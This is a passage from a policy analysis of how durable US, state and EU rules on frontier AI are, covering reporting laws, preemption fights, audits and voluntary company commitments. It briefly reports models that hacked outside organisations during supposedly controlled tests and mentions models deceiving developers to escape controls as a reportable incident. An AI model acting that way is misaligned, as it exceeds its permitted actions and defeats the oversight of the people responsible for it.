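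After its staff cuts, CISA kept up its specific duties better than its general duty to assist others. Obernolte's bill mostly contains general duties. CISA's experience suggests that the most helpful changes to the bill would be to replace "may" with "must" for publishing evaluations, with an exception for dangerous details, and to set deadlines. Officials would then find it harder and more embarrassing to neglect this duty.

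Cantwell's approach would go further, because developers would need test results to comply with the law and would complain if the government stopped providing them. It would also give the centre its first real opponents, since some companies would face new costs. Obernolte's version is easier to pass, but also easier to neglect, because it would require hardly anyone to do anything.

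## Reporting duties for AI developers

CAISI learns only what AI companies agree to show it. From October 2023 to January 2025, Biden's Executive Order 14110 also required companies that trained the largest models to report to the government. No federal statute or rule has replaced that requirement. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws of their own, and Trump and members of Congress have tried several times to override them.

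### The federal duty that disappeared

Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mostly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe how they trained a model, how they protected its weights (the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it), and how it did in tests where people tried to make it cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

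Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about industry's capacity to serve national defence. Critics argued that Congress had meant the law for military supplies, and no court settled the issue.

The department ran a pilot survey in 2024. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau whether they had crossed the threshold or expected to within six months, and then answered its questions. The bureau expected that at most 15 companies would have to report. The comment period ended on 11 October. The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the duty counts as revoked.

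### Where the duty could have become harder to undo

Congress could have written the duty into law, as it did for cyber incidents with CIRCIA. CISA missed its deadline for the CIRCIA rule but still has to finish it, whereas nobody had to finish the AI rule. Because of such delays, Congress would have protected the AI duty better by placing it directly on companies, so that reports were due even if officials never wrote a rule. A statute would also have removed the duty's dependence on the Defense Production Act power that Biden used, which was due to expire on 30 September 2025, the same day as the 2015 information-sharing law.

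Without legislation, the department needed to move faster, because a final rule had to reach Congress before some point in August 2024 to be safe from repeal under the Congressional Review Act. The bureau took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish a proposal, so it had missed that date before the public could comment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still had 101 days between the end of the comment period on its AI reporting rule and Trump's inauguration. That was probably enough time to finish the rule, because the bureau proposed its rule on connected cars two weeks after the AI rule and finished it four days before Trump took office. The cars rule survived, but it was aimed at China and Russia. The AI rule applied mainly to American companies, and Trump had campaigned on repealing the executive order behind it.

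Finishing the AI rule late might have backfired, because Congress could then have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which would also have blocked any similar rule later. Since the bureau left the rule unfinished, a future president can try again, provided Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's powers in force.

The duty also had no obvious defenders outside the government. Companies that report hacks to CISA can get warnings in return, but developers would have received nothing comparable for reporting their training runs.

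The government may have needed those reports in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, and that the government had apparently been caught by surprise. Regular test results might have given officials earlier notice, though CAISI already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models.

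### Three state laws

Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but state laws now use its computing threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
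| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Department of Financial Services has some | None stated |

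California developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing about.

State laws generally define a reportable incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death or injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares those laws with a federal proposal. A developer would probably not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone. One exception to the harm requirement is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

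The fines are small. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A prosecutor could ask for more by counting several violations. Bad publicity probably matters more to these companies than the fines.

Illinois added audits because a company's own reports are hard to check. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Bullock doubts that the audits will work as written. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The law requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted practices, and gives no state agency explicit power to define either. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of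 their financial accounts, but those auditors need licences and answer to a regulator.

No state law has yet come under a state government that opposes it, since Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in all three states when the laws passed. Enforcement may still vary with the attorney general. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

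### Attempts to override the states

The larger danger to these laws comes from Washington. With a single preemption clause, Congress could end all three.

A proposal in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters cut this to five years to win votes, but in July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders later considered adding a block on state laws to the annual defence bill, but dropped that too. It also describes plans by an industry-backed political group to spend millions of dollars against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The act had created opponents before it took effect, an example of policy feedback working against a policy.

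Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the strategy depends on winning in court or on states backing down. A later president could also revoke the order immediately.

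The White House therefore still wanted a statute. In March 2026 it published a framework asking Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. Biometric Update reported that under the framework, states would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety but could not regulate AI development, which the White House described as "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

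### What Congress offered in exchange

The next proposals would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party.

| | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
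|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | To CAISI within 15 days | To a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, over three years |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months for large developers | A yearly audit for large developers; a licensed verifier reporting at least every six months for the very largest |
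| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws overridden | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | New duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of the override | After three years | None |

Both would have gone beyond the state laws in some ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. Its spending test would also cover a company that has spent billions on models but sold little. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by another route. Companies might defend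 the law because that limit would rule out another improvised ban like the one on Fable 5.

The June draft met opposition from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

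Much of the dispute was over how far the clause reached. Trahan's office named the three state frontier laws and a California law on disclosing training data, among others. Bullock thought courts would go further and consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cited a Supreme Court case that struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

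The FRONTIER Act addressed much of this objection. It limited the override to three subjects on which it also created federal duties, and it expressly protected state laws on children, consumer protection and the states' own use of AI. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the new clause had no expiry date and would restrict the states permanently.

### How a later government could weaken the FRONTIER Act

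The July bill left several openings like those that have weakened CIRCIA. Its override of state laws would have applied as soon as the bill became law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. Most of the federal duties would have started later. Large developers would have had a year to arrange their first audit, and the department would have had 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Verifiers would have begun work only after the department licensed one with enough capacity, and developers would then have had up to another year to hire it.

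If an administration opposed to the law took office before the department had licensed anyone, it could delay the licences, much as officials delayed the CIRCIA rule, and keep the verification duty from starting. States could not fill the gap, because the override would still be in force.

The department could also use rules to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The new thresholds would still have to cover the developers who posed catastrophic risks, so a court could block an extreme increase, but a moderate one could exempt several companies.

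The best protection against a president who chose not to enforce the law was a role for the states. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and sue developers who broke the federal law. A president could tell the Justice Department to ignore violations, as Trump did with the TikTok law, but could not give California the same instruction. However, the opt-in depended on procedures that the Commerce Department "may" write, and a federal lawsuit would suspend a state's suit over the same violation. A hostile administration could keep the states out by not writing the procedures or by filing its own lawsuits.

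### After the November elections

The July bill, H.R. 9925, had seen no action by early September beyond its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported later that month that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Like the CAISI bill, H.R. 9925 will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

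Its successors look different. Democrats won both chambers in November, and by early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do its two main rivals:

- The SAFE AI Act is a draft by Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They had released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.
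- The MONITOR Act, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Trump can veto any of them, and Democrats alone will not have the votes to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter rules. There may be some room for a deal. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, was negotiating a safety bill with two senior Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune.

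The administration is also no longer opposed to outside checks. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If this requirement rests only on a presidential instruction, as Biden's reporting duty did, it will be just as easy to undo.

### Would one federal law last longer than several state laws?

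Supporters of a single federal law can point out that one act of Congress could override all of the state laws, even though three legislatures would have to repeal them separately. A state also has less power over companies based elsewhere, and its laws may fail in court if they burden trade between states. The federal government has more money, more technical staff and more experience of writing detailed rules. Bullock argues that it needs to start building the capacity to regulate AI now, because serious regulation would have to be federal and would take years to prepare.

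Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also wanted a single standard instead of a patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. They expected bipartisan agreement to protect it. When Obernolte and Trahan published the June draft, they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". The British and Australian cases support this view.

The American cases are less encouraging, since none of the four cyber policies that rested on a federal statute alone kept its full effect. A federal AI law would depend on the Commerce Department, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A president can weaken a federal law through appointments and neglect, but has no such control over a California state office. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws and could strengthen them as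 models improve. Bullock mainly fears that preemption would fix the rules at whatever Congress could agree on in 2026. He supports a federal law but thought the June draft would do more harm than good unless its drafters narrowed its override of state laws.

Congress can pass a federal law that leaves the state laws in force, so that if one government stopped enforcing its law, the other could continue. The drawback is duplicate reporting, which California's SB 53 partly addresses. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then comply with the state law by following the federal rule. If the federal government weakens the rule below that standard, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state duty returns. A developer that breaks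 the designated federal rule also breaks California law, so the state can act even if the federal government does not.

This arrangement resembles CIRCIA's exception for companies that already report elsewhere, but the government that waives its own report keeps the power to ask for it again. It is probably the most durable option available, as long as Congress does not override it.

The November elections make federal preemption of state AI laws less likely for now. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the new Congress could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Neither party has given up preemption for good, though, and a 2027 bill that leaves state laws alone would not stop a later Congress from overriding them.

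### The European Union's AI Act

American developers that sell in the European Union have reporting duties there regardless of changes in American policy. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the model's developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

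These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the largest single fine under the New York and Illinois laws.

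The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of those systems also have to report serious incidents, and the proposal would postpone their duties by up to 16 months, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the start date for the duties on developers of the largest models. Those duties already applied, while most providers of high-risk systems had not yet had to comply with theirs.

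## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers

Before SB 53 and the EU's AI Act applied to frontier developers, the main limits on them were promises they had made to governments. Such a promise can end when the government stops asking whether the company is keeping it, or when the company stops keeping it. Neither has to announce this, so outsiders may learn of it late or not at all.

| Commitment | Who made it | Main promise | Who checks | Effect of a change of government |
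|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information on risks | Nobody in particular | No sign that Trump's officials followed it up |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and stop if the risk is too high | Nobody in particular | Little in Britain or South Korea |
| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Five developers | Let the US institute test models | The institute | Kept, but with less publication since 2026 |
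| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None yet |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing and alerts about incidents | Nobody in particular | None yet |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden White House on a list of safeguards. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to have models tested internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).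 The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Trump could not revoke these commitments, because the companies had made them. They had not expired either. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count, so each company can probably decide for itself.

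The change of government still had some effect. About six weeks into Trump's second term, Anthropic removed the commitments from the web page where it reported on its safety work, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (2025). The company then said it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. No official had complained, and Anthropic restored the commitments after an outside group noticed the removal, though it might have done so anyway.

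*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) tries to measure compliance by scoring all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

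A zero here means that a company had published no evidence that it protected its weights, though some of the 11 may have protected them well. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct. But the government had no other way to check most of these promises, so it could not have known more about them than the researchers did.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories were more international than those of the White House commitments and included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and the Chinese company now known as Z.ai.

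Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the level at which it considered severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this. These promises were much stronger than anything in the 2023 list, but each company chose its own limits.

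METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight of the 20 had not fulfilled even this simple part of the promise, which anyone can check with a web search.

Power has changed hands in both host countries since the Seoul summit, and neither new government has disowned or enforced the commitments. In an August 2025 open letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing safety information alongside it. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and Britain had no law under which a minister could decide who was right.

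### Two companies that loosened their own frameworks

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. The revision also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the dangers tracked under the framework and left it to other company policies.

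In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3 in February 2026, Time magazine reported. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone while others raced ahead would not have helped anyone. But the new version also added some duties, such as regular public reports on risk.

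Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to develop a model that is too risky. Its change is hard to reconcile with that promise, but governments could only complain.

Both companies gave competition as a reason, and neither waited for a change of government. Competition and a change of government can each end a promise, but the two are connected. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. When a government stops asking for such promises, a company that keeps an expensive one has less reason to expect that its rivals will ever have to match it.

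### Promises to an office that uses them

The agreements to let the US institute test models have held up better than the other American promises. They continued after the institute was renamed, and three more developers signed in 2026. This is probably because the institute's staff use the access every time a company has a new model, so they would notice within weeks if a company stopped cooperating.

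The public now benefits less from the arrangement. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing evaluations left the testing in place but sent the results through internal government channels. A company whose model does badly now answers mainly to officials.

### Trump's accord and the Paris Call

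In September 2026 the White House again began asking AI developers for voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests that were supposed to be controlled. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

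The accord has fewer than 400 words (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether these work, and a board committee at each company to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would work to keep their models from hacking "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

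Five of the six signers of the Trump AI accord had promised Biden outside testing three years earlier. Microsoft and Amazon had made the same promise but did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed on the text. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

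Trump called the accord "morally binding". Éric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that broke it. He also thought, however, that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the SI Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim" for a board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines are part of the voluntary pledge rather than an order, and the auditors have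 no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A promise to hire an auditor is better than most of the 2023 commitments because it is easy to verify, but each company picks its own auditor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so that auditors would not depend on pleasing the companies they audit. Currently, the only outside body following up is a task force that the next president can disband.

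The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has different signers. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, although both companies made promises to Trump. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but made no promises to Trump, which suggests that companies choose the promises that suit them.

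France had also declined to join a stricter text in September, when more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Britain and the United States stayed out too. The Paris Call may soon face a change of government, since President Emmanuel Macron cannot run in the French election in spring 2027.

### Executive Order 14409

The accord added to an earlier voluntary scheme. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the administration was rethinking its hard line against AI safety measures, partly because of security concerns about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. On 2 June, about 16 months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

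Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the order, it can ask the government whether this is a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of the model's hacking ability, and the agency's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can then use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get a similar one.

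Trump specified that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order does not address models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework for these arrangements. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. In September CBS News found the framework still unpublished, and the nonprofit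 Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centres already funded by the Defense Department carry out the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers.

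Others doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as Trump says. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments, which would matter a great deal to Britain's institute. In August a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The government can also pressure developers in other ways. In June it used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, and a company that declines to join the framework may worry about that precedent even if nobody mentions it.

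### Would the framework outlast Trump?

The AI framework looks weak because it lacks both features that went with survival in cyber policy. No agency has issued a binding rule under a power from Congress, and the framework restricts American companies' models rather than foreign ones. Of the nine cyber policies in the earlier comparison that had neither feature, only the NIST Cybersecurity Framework was kept. It lasted partly because it was public, so other bodies could build it into their own rules and contracts. They cannot do this with the AI framework because they have not seen it.

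The framework has more in common with the rules for military cyber operations, which are also secret and which a powerful agency has defended. The aim of disrupting hackers abroad has lasted through two changes of party, but presidents have repeatedly changed who must approve an operation. Similarly, the NSA will want to keep early access to models whoever is president, but a new administration could give the final decision to a civilian agency or publish the criteria. The draft bills that Democrats are now promoting would replace voluntary access with a regulator that could block a release.

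The companies would probably not fight to keep the scheme, but they have little reason to attack it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). But thirty days is a long time when competitors release models every few weeks, and a company that thought its rivals were skipping the step would be tempted to skip it too, without the public knowing. If a president let the scheme decline, outsiders could not tell whether it still worked, as with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, though flaws that the trusted partners had already fixed would stay fixed.

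### Turning a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 turned the central promise of the Seoul commitments into law. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows the framework. The state attorney general can sue over breaches of these duties and of the law's incident-reporting requirements.

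This changes both ways a promise can end. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it cannot quietly ignore it. The duty also remains whether or not the president's staff, or anyone else in Washington, takes an interest.

Voluntary commitments probably made SB 53 easier to pass. Companies that already had a framework faced little extra cost, and stood to gain if their competitors had to write one too. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), the company wrote that the largest developers already followed many of the bill's practices, and that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This is a kind of policy feedback, in which the voluntary commitments created supporters for the law.

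The European Union links promises to law in another way. The AI Act states the duties of developers of models with "systemic risk" only in general terms. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to adopt a safety framework, define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that level. They give the framework to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

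Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can cite it as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, and one that does not must show that it meets the same duties by other means. Most of the leading American developers signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta must still obey the act, and the Commission can fine it for violations. A signer that left the code would also remain bound by the act, whereas a company can escape the Seoul commitments by leaving them.

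### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

The objection to laws like SB 53 is that they punish candour by putting the companies with the most ambitious promises at the greatest legal risk. A prosecutor can enforce a company's written promise to stop training when a model passes a certain test, but can do little with a promise to "consider appropriate measures". SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a careful lawyer can satisfy the law with a vague document.

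Anthropic's conduct partly fits this. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary document that might go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause.

But the timing does not show that the law was the cause. OpenAI added its escape clause more than eight months before SB 53 took effect, when nothing bound it, and both companies explained their changes by pointing to rivals that had made no such promise. If competition leads companies to weaken their promises, a duty on every large developer should slow the weakening, because it removes part of the advantage of promising less. Publishing each change with reasons also makes a retreat more embarrassing. And two documents may be better than one if the binding one sets a minimum and the company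 can aim higher in the other.

A legal minimum for safety commitments is useful only if its standard is meaningful, and under SB 53 each company writes its own. TSA has a better arrangement for pipelines because it must approve each operator's security plan and can send back a vague one. The EU's code is closer to the TSA model because the Commission can judge whether a framework is good enough. To do the same, California would need to keep funding officials who can tell a serious AI safety framework from an empty one.
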